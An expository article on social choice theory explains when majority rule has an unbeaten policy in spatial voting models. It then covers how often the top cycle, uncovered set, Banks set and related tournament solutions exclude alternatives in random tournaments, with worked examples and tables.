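McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, stress that Plott's conditions are necessary only if at most one voter's ideal point is at x. In their example with five voters, two have their ideal point at x and the other three surround it. Defeating x takes three votes, but no step away from x benefits all three surrounding voters. So x is a majority winner even if no two of those voters' gradients point in opposite directions. When one voter's ideal point is at x, the opposed pairs are necessary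 only if the number of voters is also odd.

A simpler test for Euclidean preferences also covers these exceptions. Otto Davis, Morris DeGroot and Melvin Hinich proved in 1972 that a policy is unbeaten exactly when no line through it has more than half of the voters strictly on one side. In three dimensions, the test uses a plane instead of a line.

The test also works for an electorate so large that we can treat the ideal points as a continuous distribution. If the points are spread evenly over a square, every line through the centre has half of them on each side, so the centre is unbeaten. If they are spread evenly over a triangle, no policy is unbeaten. Each line from a corner to the middle of the opposite side halves the triangle, so only the point where these three lines meet could pass the test. But a line through that point parallel to a side has 5/9 of the ideal points on one side,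 so it fails too.

Requiring more than a simple majority to pass a proposal can ensure that some policy is unbeaten. *Social Choice and Electoral Competition in the General Spatial Model* (Banks, Duggan and Le Breton, 2003) cites a 1988 result by Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff that a threshold of 64 percent of the votes or more is enough for distributions with a log-concave density, such as the normal distribution.

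### A square with one corner moved

Suppose five voters have their ideal points at the centre of a square, (0, 0), and at its corners, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). Opposite corners form the pairs that Plott's conditions require, so the centre is a majority winner. Only the directions of the other ideal points from the centre matter, so the centre would still win if the one at (1, 1) moved along the diagonal to (5, 5).

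Now move that voter to (1, 0.5) instead, which is off the diagonal. The proposal (0.12, −0.16) then defeats the centre by three votes to two:

| Voter's ideal point | Distance to the centre | Distance to the proposal | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 1.414 | 1.400 | Proposal |
| (1, −1) | 1.414 | 1.217 | Proposal |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.118 | 1.100 | Proposal |
| (−1, 1) | 1.414 | 1.612 | Centre |
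| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.200 | Centre |

No other policy is unbeaten either. An unbeaten policy would have to be some voter's ideal point, and a small step inwards from any of the four outer ideal points benefits all the other voters. A smaller shift off the diagonal also leaves no unbeaten policy, although the proposal that defeats the centre then has to be closer to it.

### Why random ideal points almost never work

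If voters' ideal points are drawn independently from a continuous distribution over a plane, no two coincide, with probability 1. For an odd number of voters, three or more, Plott's conditions then require one voter's ideal point to lie on the line between the ideal points in each pair of other voters, so at least three ideal points must lie on one line. But the line through any two ideal points has no area, so a third falls on it with probability zero. Because there are finitely many sets of three voters, the probability that any three ideal points lie on one line is also zero. The same argument works in three or more dimensions.

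Four voters in a plane, by contrast, always have an unbeaten policy. If their ideal points form a convex quadrilateral, that policy is the point where the diagonals cross. Otherwise one voter's ideal point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, and that point is unbeaten. Defeating it would take the votes of all three outer voters, but no move away from it benefits all three. Both arrangements survive small shifts in the ideal points, because the diagonals still cross and the inner point stays inside the triangle.

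With six voters, small shifts in the voters' positions may not change whether an unbeaten policy exists. If five voters are at the corners of a regular pentagon and the sixth is at its centre, there is an unbeaten policy, and there still is one after small shifts. If all six are at the corners of a hexagon, there is one only if the three long diagonals meet at a single point. They do in a regular hexagon, but not after most small shifts, and further shifts that are small enough will not bring an unbeaten policy back.

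Tovey (2010), in *The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model*, proved that the first outcome soon becomes rare. For m = 2j voters, with j at least 3, the argument bounds the probability of an unbeaten policy by

2 × j!/jʲ.

The bound is 0.44 for six voters, 0.03 for twelve and 0.0007 for twenty. It holds for any distribution that gives every line probability zero.

With 2j voters, where 2j is at least six, an unbeaten policy must, with probability 1, be some voter's ideal point. A vertical line through that point must split the other 2j−1 voters into j on one side and j−1 on the other, which has probability 1/j. Lines drawn from each of the j−1 voters through the point cut the opposite half of the plane into j sectors, and each sector must contain exactly one of the j voters there. Otherwise, a line rotating around the point would at some angle have a majority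 on one side. The chance of one voter per sector is highest when all the sectors are equally likely, and then it is j!/jʲ. Multiplying this by 1/j and by the number of voters, 2j, gives the bound.

In three dimensions, the exception for even groups of four or more disappears. Suppose x is one voter's ideal point, and consider a plane through x and the ideal points of two other voters. An odd number of voters, m−3, remains, so one side of the plane has at least (m−2)/2 of them. Tilting the plane slightly adds the two other voters on it to that side, which then has at least m/2 + 1 voters, a majority. In two dimensions, a line through x usually contains only one other voter's ideal point. The remaining m−2 voters can split equally, and adding one voter to either half doesn't make a majority. If an unbeaten x isn't a voter's ideal point, it must lie on at least two lines that each join a pair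 of voters' ideal points, and in three dimensions two such lines almost never meet. With only two voters, a majority requires both, so every policy on the segment between their ideal points is unbeaten in any number of dimensions.

Schofield and McKelvey (1987), in *Generalized Symmetry Conditions at a Core Point*, extended the gradient conditions to arbitrary voting rules. The core is the set of unbeaten policies. *Structural Instability of the Core* gives an "instability dimension" for rules that require a fixed number of votes. If the space has no boundary, the core is almost always empty in that dimension or higher. If it has a boundary, the threshold may be one dimension higher.

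A budget limit shows why boundaries help. Suppose legislators divide a limited sum between two programmes, and each would like to spend more in total than the limit allows. Any plan that leaves money unspent loses unanimously to the nearest plan that spends it all. The plans that spend it all lie on a line, and the median of the legislators' favourite plans on that line is the majority winner. A majority winner still exists if the legislators' ideal points change slightly.

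### Nowhere dense is not the same as improbable

*A Note about the "Nowhere Denseness" of Societies Having an Equilibrium* (Rubinstein, 1979) reaches a similar conclusion without using probabilities. A society here is a list of voters' preferences, and it has an equilibrium if some policy is unbeaten. Under the Kannai topology, which defines when two preferences are close to each other, the societies that have an equilibrium form a nowhere dense set. This means that every region of possible societies, however small, contains a smaller region without any of them.

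Banks and colleagues proved a more general version that also covers infinite electorates. They also showed that the set of societies with an equilibrium is closed. So an arbitrarily small change can remove the equilibrium from any society that has one, while a society without one will still have none after any sufficiently small change.

A nowhere dense set can have positive probability. Remove the middle quarter of the interval from 0 to 1, then a piece of length 1/16 from the middle of each remaining part, then pieces of length 1/64, and so on. The remaining set is nowhere dense, but the removed pieces add up to 1/2, so a random point lands in the remaining set half the time. Conversely, the set of fractions has probability zero but isn't nowhere dense, because every interval contains fractions. We therefore can't infer from Rubinstein's theorem how often a random society has an equilibrium.

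The theorem also allows preferences to change in more ways than a shift of ideal points. Banks and colleagues explain that Rubinstein assumes only that preferences are continuous, so the result holds in any number of dimensions. It applies even on a line, where a winner would be guaranteed if preferences were single-peaked.

For example, suppose three voters on a line have median ideal point p. We choose three policies a, b and c close to p, and add a small bump to each voter's utility at each of them, just high enough that all three voters prefer a, b and c to p. If the heights of the bumps follow the rankings abc, bca and cab, the three policies form a majority cycle, and every other policy loses to at least one of them. Utility barely varies near p, so the bumps can be as low as we like. But the new preferences have several peaks. If we allow only single-peaked preferences, a majority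 winner still exists.

### From one policy to almost any other

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that if voters have Euclidean preferences in two or more dimensions and no policy is unbeaten, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. The top cycle, the set of alternatives that reach every other through a chain of victories, is then the whole space. Majority rule therefore doesn't confine the choice to a small group of central policies that beat everything else.

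In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended this to continuous preferences, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Virtually all policies then belong to one cycle, unless very restrictive conditions hold on the cycle's boundary.

A short agenda shows how the chain works. Let three voters, A, B and C, have their ideal points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and start from the policy (3, 3). If we reflect a policy across the line through two voters' ideal points, both voters are exactly as far from the reflection as from the original. A proposal slightly nearer than the reflection therefore wins both their votes. Repeating this with different pairs moves the policy outwards:

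| Current policy | Proposal | Supporters | Their distances to the current policy | Their distances to the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (6, 6) | B and C | 7.6 and 7.6 | 7.2 and 7.2 |
| (6, 6) | (6, −5) | A and B | 8.5 and 7.2 | 7.8 and 6.4 |
| (6, −5) | (14, 4) | B and C | 6.4 and 16.2 | 5.7 and 15.2 |
| (14, 4) | (−13, 4) | A and C | 14.6 and 15.2 | 13.6 and 14.3 |
| (−13, 4) | (6, 22) | B and C | 23.3 and 14.3 | 22.4 and 13.4 |

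All three voters prefer the starting policy, (3, 3), to the final one, (6, 22). A is 4.2 from (3, 3) and 22.8 from (6, 22), and the other two are also much closer to (3, 3). A sixth vote between these two policies would return the group to the start, completing a cycle.

The same method can reach any target. The agenda setter first moves the policy so far out that a majority prefers the target to it, and then proposes the target.

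### The uncovered set stays near the centre

The uncovered set excludes far more than the top cycle does. A policy y covers x if y beats x and everything that x beats. If all the voters prefer y to x, y covers x, because anyone who prefers x to a third policy also prefers y to it. So (3, 3) covers (6, 22), although a chain of votes leads from the first to the second. With Euclidean preferences, every uncovered policy lies inside the region bounded by the voters' ideal points, which in this example is the triangle ABC.

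*The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and colleagues, 1987) gives another limit, for an odd number of voters in a plane. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If there is a majority winner, all the median lines pass through it. Otherwise, the size of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line, measures how far the lines are from meeting at one point.

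Let r be the radius of the yolk, and suppose that y beats x. A majority of the voters are on y's side of the halfway line, so the median line parallel to it is on that side too. The yolk reaches this median line, so the yolk's centre is less than r behind the halfway line, if it is behind it at all. Let s be the distance between x and y, and let d_x and d_y be their distances from the yolk's centre. Then

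d_y² − d_x² < 2rs ≤ 2r(d_x + d_y).

Dividing by d_x + d_y gives d_y − d_x < 2r, so no single vote can move policy outwards by as much as the yolk's diameter. In the agenda above, r is about 2.93, so this limit is about 5.9.

This also limits the uncovered set to policies within 4r of the yolk's centre. Suppose that a policy z is farther away than that. Every policy within 2r of the centre beats z, so every policy that z beats is more than 2r from the centre. The centre beats all of those policies and z itself, so it covers z. McKelvey established this limit in later work. Feld and colleagues reduced it to 3.7r by using a covering policy 0.4r from the centre, on the side opposite z.

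The yolk tends to shrink as the number of voters grows, and the uncovered set shrinks with it. Banks and colleagues consider ideal points drawn at random from a symmetric density in several dimensions. Even when the probability that a finite sample has an unbeaten policy is zero, the uncovered set converges to the centre of the distribution as the sample grows. The sample never has the exact symmetry that Plott's conditions require, but its approximate symmetry keeps the uncovered policies close together.

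If an odd number of Euclidean voters has a majority winner, that winner is the only uncovered policy. With an even number of voters, other policies can be uncovered too. *The Uncovered Set and the Core* (Bhattacharya, Brosi and Ciardiello, 2018) gives an example with four voters whose ideal points are the corners of a square. The centre is the only unbeaten policy, but it ties with some others and so can't cover them. The uncovered set consists of four petal-shaped regions that reach from the centre to the sides of the square.

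### Does this make majority rule chaotic?

Some political scientists took McKelvey's theorems to mean that "anything can happen" under majority rule. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) quote this phrase in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*. According to Banks and colleagues, William Riker and others concluded that political outcomes are arbitrary and depend on the details of particular institutions.

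The main reply is that the theorems prove only that a chain of votes exists, not that a group is likely to follow it. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller argue that moving policy towards the centre is much easier than moving it away. Each vote can move policy at most 2r further from the yolk's centre, so in the three-voter example it takes at least 171 votes to move it 1,000 units outwards, whereas a single vote can bring it back. To move policy that far, an agenda setter would have to choose each proposal carefully and prevent anyone else from proposing a central policy.

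The voters would also have to ignore the effects of later votes. In the first vote of the example, C supports (6, 6) over (3, 3) because it is 0.4 units closer to C's ideal point, but the second vote leaves C with a policy 16.2 units away. Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, studied voters who reject a proposal they prefer to the current policy if a policy that could then replace it would be worse for them than the current one. Under fairly general conditions, some policies are stable when voters behave this way. But a stable policy isn't necessarily a good outcome, because there may be another policy that every voter prefers.

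Competition between candidates also favours central policies. When two candidates care only about winning and no policy is unbeaten, any equilibrium requires them to choose at random among several positions. Banks and colleagues report that all these positions lie in the uncovered set. For a large and roughly symmetric electorate, this confines the candidates to a small central region. In a small committee, the uncovered set may exclude little. If three voters have their ideal points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, it is the whole triangle.

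## If no winner exists, do the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Banks set narrow the choice?

With spatial preferences, the uncovered set can keep the choice near the centre even when the top cycle is the whole space. A group choosing among job candidates or holiday rentals may have no such space, only the majority relation, which is a tournament when the number of voters is odd. The top cycle, the uncovered set and the Banks set are tournament solutions, which are rules that select a nonempty set of "best" alternatives from any tournament. All three can exclude alternatives, but they almost never do so in a large uniform random tournament.

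### The three sets in a tournament of four

Suppose a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a. Every alternative loses at least once, so there is no Condorcet winner.

The top cycle is the set of alternatives that can reach all the others through a path of victories. Here it contains all four, because a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a.

The uncovered set leaves out any alternative that another one covers. In the example, b covers c, because b beats c and everything that c beats, which is only d. Nothing covers a, b or d, so they form the uncovered set.

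A chain is a subset of alternatives that contains no cycle, so its members have a clear order and the top one beats all the rest. A chain is maximal if adding any other alternative would create a cycle. The Banks set contains the top member of every maximal chain. In the example, the maximal chains are {a, b, c}, topped by a; {b, c, d}, topped by b; and {d, a}, topped by d. Alternative c tops only {c, d} and {c}. Since b can be added at the top of either, neither is maximal, and c is not in the Banks set.

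| Alternative | Beats | Loses to | Top cycle | Uncovered set | Banks set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | d | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| b | c, d | a | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| c | d | a, b | Yes | No | No |
| d | a | b, c | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Tournament Solutions*, use the same tournament to compare these and several other rules.

Equivalently, an alternative is uncovered exactly when it can reach every other in at most two steps. If y beats x but doesn't cover it, then x beats some z that beats y, so x reaches y through z. If y covers x, there is no such z. In the example, c needs three steps to reach b, through d and a.

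A similar test works for the Banks set. An alternative x is in the Banks set exactly when the alternatives it beats include a chain such that nothing that beats x also beats every member of the chain. Adding x at the top may not make this chain maximal, but an alternative that beats x could join only by beating all the other members too, and none does. So x stays on top however far we extend the chain.

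An alternative x is uncovered if every alternative that beats x loses to something x beats. It is in the Banks set if the alternatives that x beats, and that defeat those superiors, can also be chosen to form a chain. The Banks set is therefore always part of the uncovered set, which is part of the top cycle.

The Banks set can be strictly smaller than the uncovered set, as Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, showed with an example of nine alternatives. Seven of them are enough to see why. Let x beat u, v and w, which form a cycle, and let x have three superiors:

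| Superior of x | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| p | x, u, v | w |
| q | x, v, w | u |
| r | x, w, u | v |

Each alternative that beats x loses to one of u, v and w, so x is uncovered. But a chain headed by x can contain at most two of those three, and one of the alternatives that beat x then beats the whole chain, so x is not in the Banks set. Reversing any one result among u, v and w would turn them into a chain and put x in the Banks set.

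When a Condorcet winner exists, all three sets contain only that winner. Banks proved that when none exists, the Banks set has at least three members, so the other two sets do too.

### Agendas and voters who look ahead

A simple argument for the top cycle is that it seems odd for a group to select an alternative and reject another that beats it. Moulin, an economist who compared several tournament solutions in 1986, credits Thomas Schwartz with proving that the top cycle is the smallest selection that avoids this.

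The top cycle can still include an option that every voter ranks below another. Three voters with the rankings abcd, bcda and dabc produce the tournament above. They all prefer b to c, yet c is in the top cycle because majority votes can lead the group from b to a, then to d and finally to c. Moulin gives this example with different letters and traces it to Fishburn.

A single upset can also make the top cycle very large. If each of 100 numbered alternatives beats every alternative with a higher number, except that 100 beats 1, the top cycle contains all 100. The uncovered set contains only 1, 2 and 100. The Banks set contains the same three, because it lies within the uncovered set and must have at least three members.

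The political scientist Nicholas Miller and, independently, Fishburn introduced the uncovered set in 1977. In a 1980 article quoted by Fey, Miller complained that with a large top cycle the possible decisions are "not narrowed down at all". Miller wanted to know which outcomes are possible when voters look ahead instead of always voting for the alternative they prefer in the current contest.

The three-voter cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a shows the difference. If a meets b first and the winner meets c, short-sighted voters elect c. But voters who look ahead know that a would lose to c in the final vote, while b would beat c. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between c and b, and a majority prefers b. The voter with the ranking abc votes for b, even though a is their favourite, because a vote for a would help elect c.

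For a longer agenda, we can find the outcome by working backwards. We keep the alternative that enters the voting last, then take the others in reverse order of entry and keep each one that beats everything kept so far. The last one kept is the outcome. In the four-alternative tournament, suppose b first meets c, the winner meets d, and the winner of that vote meets a. We keep a, then d, which beats a. Neither b nor c beats a, so d wins.

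The alternatives we keep form a chain with the outcome on top. No alternative we passed over beats the whole chain, so the outcome is in the Banks set. Conversely, an agenda setter can get any member of the Banks set elected by placing its maximal chain at the end of the agenda, with the lowest member entering last. Banks thus proved that the set contains exactly the outcomes that this kind of agenda can produce when voters look ahead. Miller had shown only that these outcomes are uncovered.

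Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton studied agendas that are themselves in equilibrium, with no single agenda setter. They found that the possible outcomes under this voting procedure again correspond to the Banks set. Miller, Grofman and Feld, who named the set after Banks, argue that it is also relevant to voters who don't look ahead.

### The top cycle in a random tournament

In the uniform random tournament, a fair coin decides each pairwise contest. A Condorcet winner then exists among n alternatives with probability n/2ⁿ⁻¹, so a group choosing from many alternatives nearly always needs some other rule.

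The top cycle contains every alternative exactly when each alternative can reach every other, a property called strong connectedness. Equivalently, we can't split the alternatives into two groups so that every member of the first beats every member of the second. If such a split exists, nothing in the second group can reach the first. Conversely, if some x can't reach some y, then x and everything it can reach lose to all the other alternatives, which gives such a split.

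Strong connectedness is also equivalent to the existence of a Hamiltonian cycle, which passes through every alternative once. Each alternative can reach all the others by following such a cycle. For the converse, suppose the longest cycle in a strongly connected tournament leaves something out. An outsider that beats some members of the cycle and loses to others could be inserted between two neighbours, where it loses to the first and beats the second. That would make the cycle longer, so each outsider must beat every member or lose to every member. Since some path leads out of the cycle and back, some outsider u that loses to every member beats an outsider v that beats every member. Inserting u followed by v between any two neighbours would also make the cycle longer, so the longest cycle must contain every alternative.

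Moon and Moser (1962), in *Almost All Tournaments Are Irreducible*, calculated how often this happens. Let P(n) be the probability that a random tournament of n alternatives is strongly connected. For a particular set of j alternatives to be the top cycle, it must be strongly connected itself and win all j(n−j) contests against the others. There are C(n, j) sets of that size, so the top cycle has exactly j members with probability

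C(n, j) × P(j) / 2^(j(n−j)).

Adding this up for j from 1 to n−1 gives 1 − P(n), the chance that the top cycle excludes at least one alternative. Starting from P(1) = 1, we can calculate each value from the earlier ones. Moon and Moser set up the sum for the group at the bottom of the tournament rather than the top, but reversing every result shows that the probabilities are the same.

Replacing P(j) with 1 gives a simpler upper bound:

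1 − P(n) ≤ Σ C(n, j) / 2^(j(n−j)), with j running from 1 to n−1.

This is a union bound, which adds the probabilities of all possible splits and so counts a tournament with several splits more than once. The table compares it with the exact values for ten alternatives.

| Members of the top cycle | Exact probability | Term in the union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0195 | 0.0195 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0007 |
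| 3 to 7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 8 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0182 | 0.0195 |
| Any number below 10 | 0.0384 | 0.0406 |

With ten alternatives, the top cycle therefore contains all of them about 96 percent of the time. Otherwise, it usually contains either a single winner or nine alternatives. Intermediate sizes are very rare because they require many victories. For instance, the members of a top cycle of five would have to win all 25 contests against the other five alternatives.

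The two largest terms in the bound are the probabilities of a Condorcet winner and of a Condorcet loser, an alternative that loses every contest. They add up to n/2ⁿ⁻², and Moon and Moser proved that the probability of an exclusion differs from this sum by less than 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ once n is at least 14. *Asymptotic probability of irreducibles II* (Monteil and Nurligareev, 2025) quotes a more precise expansion that E. M. Wright found in 1970. Its first correction subtracts n(n−1)/2²ⁿ⁻³, the exact probability that a tournament has both a Condorcet winner and a Condorcet loser, because n/2ⁿ⁻² counts those tournaments twice.

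With twenty alternatives, the chance that the top cycle excludes any of them is only about one in 13,000. When it does, this is nearly always because one alternative wins or loses all its contests.

### How many alternatives have a rival that covers them?

The uncovered set has a stricter membership condition than the top cycle, so we should expect it to exclude more alternatives. Suppose that alternative y beats alternative x. A third alternative, z, prevents y from covering x exactly when x beats z and z beats y. Each of these results is an independent fair coin toss, so z prevents covering with probability 1/4 and leaves it possible with probability 3/4. The tosses are also independent across the n−2 other alternatives, so y covers x with probability (3/4)ⁿ⁻².

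There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and in each pair one alternative beats the other. The expected number of covering pairs is therefore

n(n−1)/2 × (3/4)ⁿ⁻².

The probability that at least one covering pair exists is at most this expected number. This is called a first-moment bound, and it is useful only when the expected number is below 1.

| Alternatives (n) | Chance that the top cycle excludes something | Expected number of covering pairs |
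|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.038 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 0.00008 | 1.07 |
| 30 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.14 |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0012 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

With 50 alternatives, the uncovered set contains all of them at least 99.8 percent of the time. With ten, it usually narrows the choice, though not by much.

To see by how much, suppose that x wins s of its n−1 contests. A superior covers x if it beats all s of the alternatives that x beats, which has probability 1/2ˢ. The contests of different superiors involve different coins, so x is uncovered with probability

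(1 − 1/2ˢ)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ.

Averaged over the possible values of s, about 7.2 of ten alternatives are uncovered, and about 19.1 of twenty. With twenty alternatives, one that wins 4 of its 19 contests is covered 62 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for one that wins 9.

In a large tournament, even the alternative with the fewest wins has too many for any other alternative to cover it. With 100 alternatives, the worst record is typically about 37 wins in 99 contests. To cover that alternative, one of the 62 or so that beat it would also have to beat all 37 that it defeated, and the chance that any of them does is about one in two billion.

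This also means that any alternative can replace any other in at most two majority votes. Coin-toss tournaments have no centre that slows this replacement, unlike the spatial model.

*Generalized Kings and Single-Elimination Winners in Random Tournaments (2021)* studies the sets between the uncovered set and the top cycle. Each consists of the alternatives that can reach every other alternative in at most k steps, for a given k. All of these sets include the uncovered set, so they exclude nothing when the uncovered set contains every alternative.

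### Fey's proof for the Banks set

The covering calculation doesn't settle the question for the Banks set, which may be smaller than the uncovered set. The Banks set is harder to calculate with because it depends on whole chains of alternatives instead of pairs. Fey proved in 2008 that it also contains every alternative with high probability.

By the test above, x is in the Banks set if the alternatives it beats include a chain such that no superior beats every member. The proof uses many separate chains that might work, so that they are very unlikely to all fail.

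Every tournament of N alternatives has a chain of at least log₂ N members, rounded down, plus one. With 1,000 alternatives, for example, there is always a chain of at least ten. To build one, we start with an alternative that wins at least half of its contests, which must exist because the average alternative wins exactly half. We put it at the top of the chain and repeat the step among the alternatives it beats. The chain reaches this length because each step leaves about half or more of the remaining alternatives.

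After finding one chain, we can set its members aside and look for another. Let k be log₂ N, rounded down. As long as at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ alternatives remain, they contain a chain of k members. This gives at least 2ᵏ⁻¹/k chains, rounded down, no two of which share a member.

Now suppose that x beats 512 of its 1,024 rivals. Then k is 9, and there are at least 28 separate chains of nine members among the alternatives that x beats. A given superior beats all nine members of a given chain with probability 1/512. There are 512 superiors, so the chance that none of them does is

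(511/512)⁵¹² ≈ 0.37.

Any one chain therefore has a reasonable chance of keeping x in the Banks set. We chose the chains by looking only at contests among the alternatives that x beats, so the contests between those alternatives and the superiors are still independent coin tosses. Each chain involves different tosses, so the probability that all 28 chains fail is 0.63²⁸, or about 3 in a million.

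The chains have about log₂ n members because some superior would too easily beat a much shorter chain. At this length, the expected number of superiors that beat a whole chain stays roughly constant as n grows, so each chain's probability of working doesn't shrink to zero. The number of separate chains grows like n/log n.

The proof also has to show that an alternative is exponentially unlikely to beat far fewer than half of its rivals, since it would then have fewer chains and more superiors. Fey uses Chernoff's inequality, which limits the probability that the number of heads in a long series of coin tosses is far from its average. For any fixed c between 0 and 1/2, x has more than (1/2 + c)(n−1) superiors with probability at most e^(−2(n−1)c²).

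If x doesn't have that many superiors, the probability that all its chains fail is at most d raised to a power of order n/log n, where d is a constant below 1. The expected number of alternatives outside the Banks set is at most n times the sum of these two probabilities. Both probabilities shrink much faster than 1/n, so the expected number tends to zero, and so does the chance that any alternative is outside the set.

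The proof establishes a result in the limit but doesn't give a good estimate for short lists. If x beats 511 of its 1,024 rivals instead of 512, k drops from 9 to 8 and the argument guarantees only sixteen chains of eight members. The bound on the probability of failure then jumps from 3 in a million to about 10 percent. With the constants Fey uses, the bound on the expected number of excluded alternatives doesn't fall below 1 until there are more than 15,000 alternatives. This is a weakness of the bound and doesn't mean that the Banks set excludes many alternatives in tournaments of that size.

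### Every alternative in almost every tournament

The theorem is that in almost all large tournaments, every alternative is in the Banks set. Fey warns that this does not mean that in every tournament almost all alternatives are in the set. When a tournament has a Condorcet winner, the Banks set contains only that winner. Such tournaments exist for any number of alternatives, but they become extremely rare as that number grows.

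Anticipating later votes therefore doesn't protect voters from the agenda setter. The Banks set contains exactly the outcomes that some agenda can produce when every voter looks ahead, so a setter who knows the majority relation of a large random tournament can almost always get any alternative elected. Finding the right agenda may be difficult, though, and Banks knew of no simple way to calculate the set.

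The Banks set is contained in the other two sets, so Fey's theorem applies to all three. Applying the uncovered set or the Banks set again to the alternatives it selected doesn't help either. In a small tournament, a second round can exclude more alternatives, but if the first round excludes none, the second starts from the same tournament and also excludes none.

A different rule might do better, but Moulin proved a theorem that limits what it could look like. Suppose that a rule can choose from any subset of the alternatives, using only the results within that subset, and that it meets three conditions:

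- **Condorcet consistency:** if one alternative beats all the others, the rule selects only that one.
- **Neutrality:** the names of the alternatives don't matter.
- **Expansion:** if the rule selects x from one subset and also from another, it selects x from the two combined.

Any such rule must select every uncovered alternative. Let x be uncovered, and compare it with each rival y. If x beats y, the rule selects x from the pair by Condorcet consistency. If y beats x, then x beats some z that beats y, so the three form a cycle. The members of a three-way cycle differ only in name, so by neutrality the rule must select all of them, including x. Together, these pairs and triples contain every alternative, so by expansion the rule selects x from the whole tournament.

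As Fey points out, every rule that meets these conditions therefore selects all the alternatives in almost all tournaments. The covering calculation proves this without the longer argument about chains. The Banks set needs its own proof because it violates expansion. In the tournament of seven, x is in the Banks set of every pair and triple that the argument uses, but not in the Banks set of the whole tournament.

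A rule that violates expansion may therefore still fail to narrow the choice in large random tournaments. In *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments*, Scott and Fey (2010) proved that the minimal covering set, another refinement of the uncovered set, also contains every alternative with high probability. Some other rules do exclude alternatives. All these results assume that an independent coin toss decides each pairwise contest. For random rankings, Colin Bell showed in 1981 that the top cycle almost surely contains every alternative when the electorate is large, and Fey's conjecture would extend this to the uncovered set and the Banks set.

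## Which tournament solutions still exclude alternatives?

In a large uniform random tournament, the Copeland rule, which picks the alternative with the most victories, nearly always selects just one. The bipartisan set contains about half of the alternatives. The minimal covering set almost always contains all of them, and computer experiments suggest that the tournament equilibrium set does too.

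Seedig (2015), in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, gives a tournament of five alternatives in which these four rules all select less than the uncovered set does:

| Alternative | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, e | d |
| b | c, d | a, e |
| c | d, e | a, b |
| d | a, e | b, c |
| e | b | a, c, d |

Alternative a covers e, and no other alternative is covered, so the uncovered set is {a, b, c, d}. The Banks set is the same. The Copeland rule selects only a, and the other three rules select {a, b, d}.

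### The minimal covering set

In this example, b beats both c and d. It fails to cover c only because c beats e, an alternative that the uncovered set excludes. Such victories don't count in the minimal covering set, which Bhaskar Dutta introduced in 1988. A set S is a covering set if, whenever we add a single outsider to S, some member of S covers it in the enlarged set. Here {a, b, d} is a covering set, because b covers c once e is removed, and a covers e. Dutta proved that every tournament has one covering set contained in all the others, which is the minimal covering set.

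To prove Fey's conjecture that this set almost always contains every alternative, Scott and Fey studied dominating sets. A set of alternatives is dominating if every alternative outside it loses to at least one member. Any tournament with n alternatives has a dominating set of at most log₂(n+1) members. We can build one with Fey's halving method for chains, except that each step continues among the alternatives that beat the chosen one. In a random tournament, a much smaller set probably isn't dominating, because some outsider is likely to beat all its members. Scott and Fey show that, with high probability, a dominating set needs more than ½ log₂ n members. With 1,000 alternatives, nine members are always enough and four are almost certainly too few.

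Let S be a covering set, and let R be a group within S that dominates S. If R is too small to dominate the whole tournament, some alternative x beats every member of R. Since R dominates S, x lies outside S and can reach every member of S in at most two steps through R. No member of S then covers x, which contradicts S being a covering set. So dominating S takes at least as many alternatives as dominating the whole tournament.

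S must therefore have at least about √n members. Each member must also lose to at least about √n/3 of the others, since otherwise that member and a few of those that beat it would dominate S. A member x can cover an outsider y only if every member of S that beats x also beats y, which has probability at most 2^(−√n/3). S has at most n members, so the probability that some member covers y is at most n × 2^(−√n/3).

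A covering set that leaves out j alternatives must cover all j of them, and their contests involve different coins. There are at most nʲ such sets, so the expected number of them that pass this test is at most

(n² × 2^(−√n/3))ʲ.

Summed over all j ≥ 1, this tends to zero. The bound is informative only when there are at least several thousand alternatives, so the theorem does not show how much the minimal covering set excludes when there are fewer.

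### The bipartisan set

The bipartisan set is defined by a game in which two players each name an alternative without knowing the other's choice. If they name the same one, neither gains anything. Otherwise, the player who named the winning alternative takes a point from the other. Players may choose at random, and a strategy is optimal if its average gain is at least zero whatever the opponent names. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton, and independently Fisher and Ryan, proved that every tournament has exactly one optimal strategy. The bipartisan set consists of the alternatives that this strategy names with positive probability.

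Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and that a player names them with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c. The player's average gain is p_c − p_b against an opponent who names a, p_a − p_c against b, and p_b − p_a against c. These three numbers add up to zero, so if none is negative, they are all zero. Each probability is therefore 1/3, as in rock, paper, scissors, and the bipartisan set contains all three alternatives.

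In the five-alternative tournament, naming each of a, b and d with probability 1/3 breaks even against those three and gains an average of 1/3 of a point against c or e. The bipartisan set always lies within the minimal covering set, and here the two are equal.

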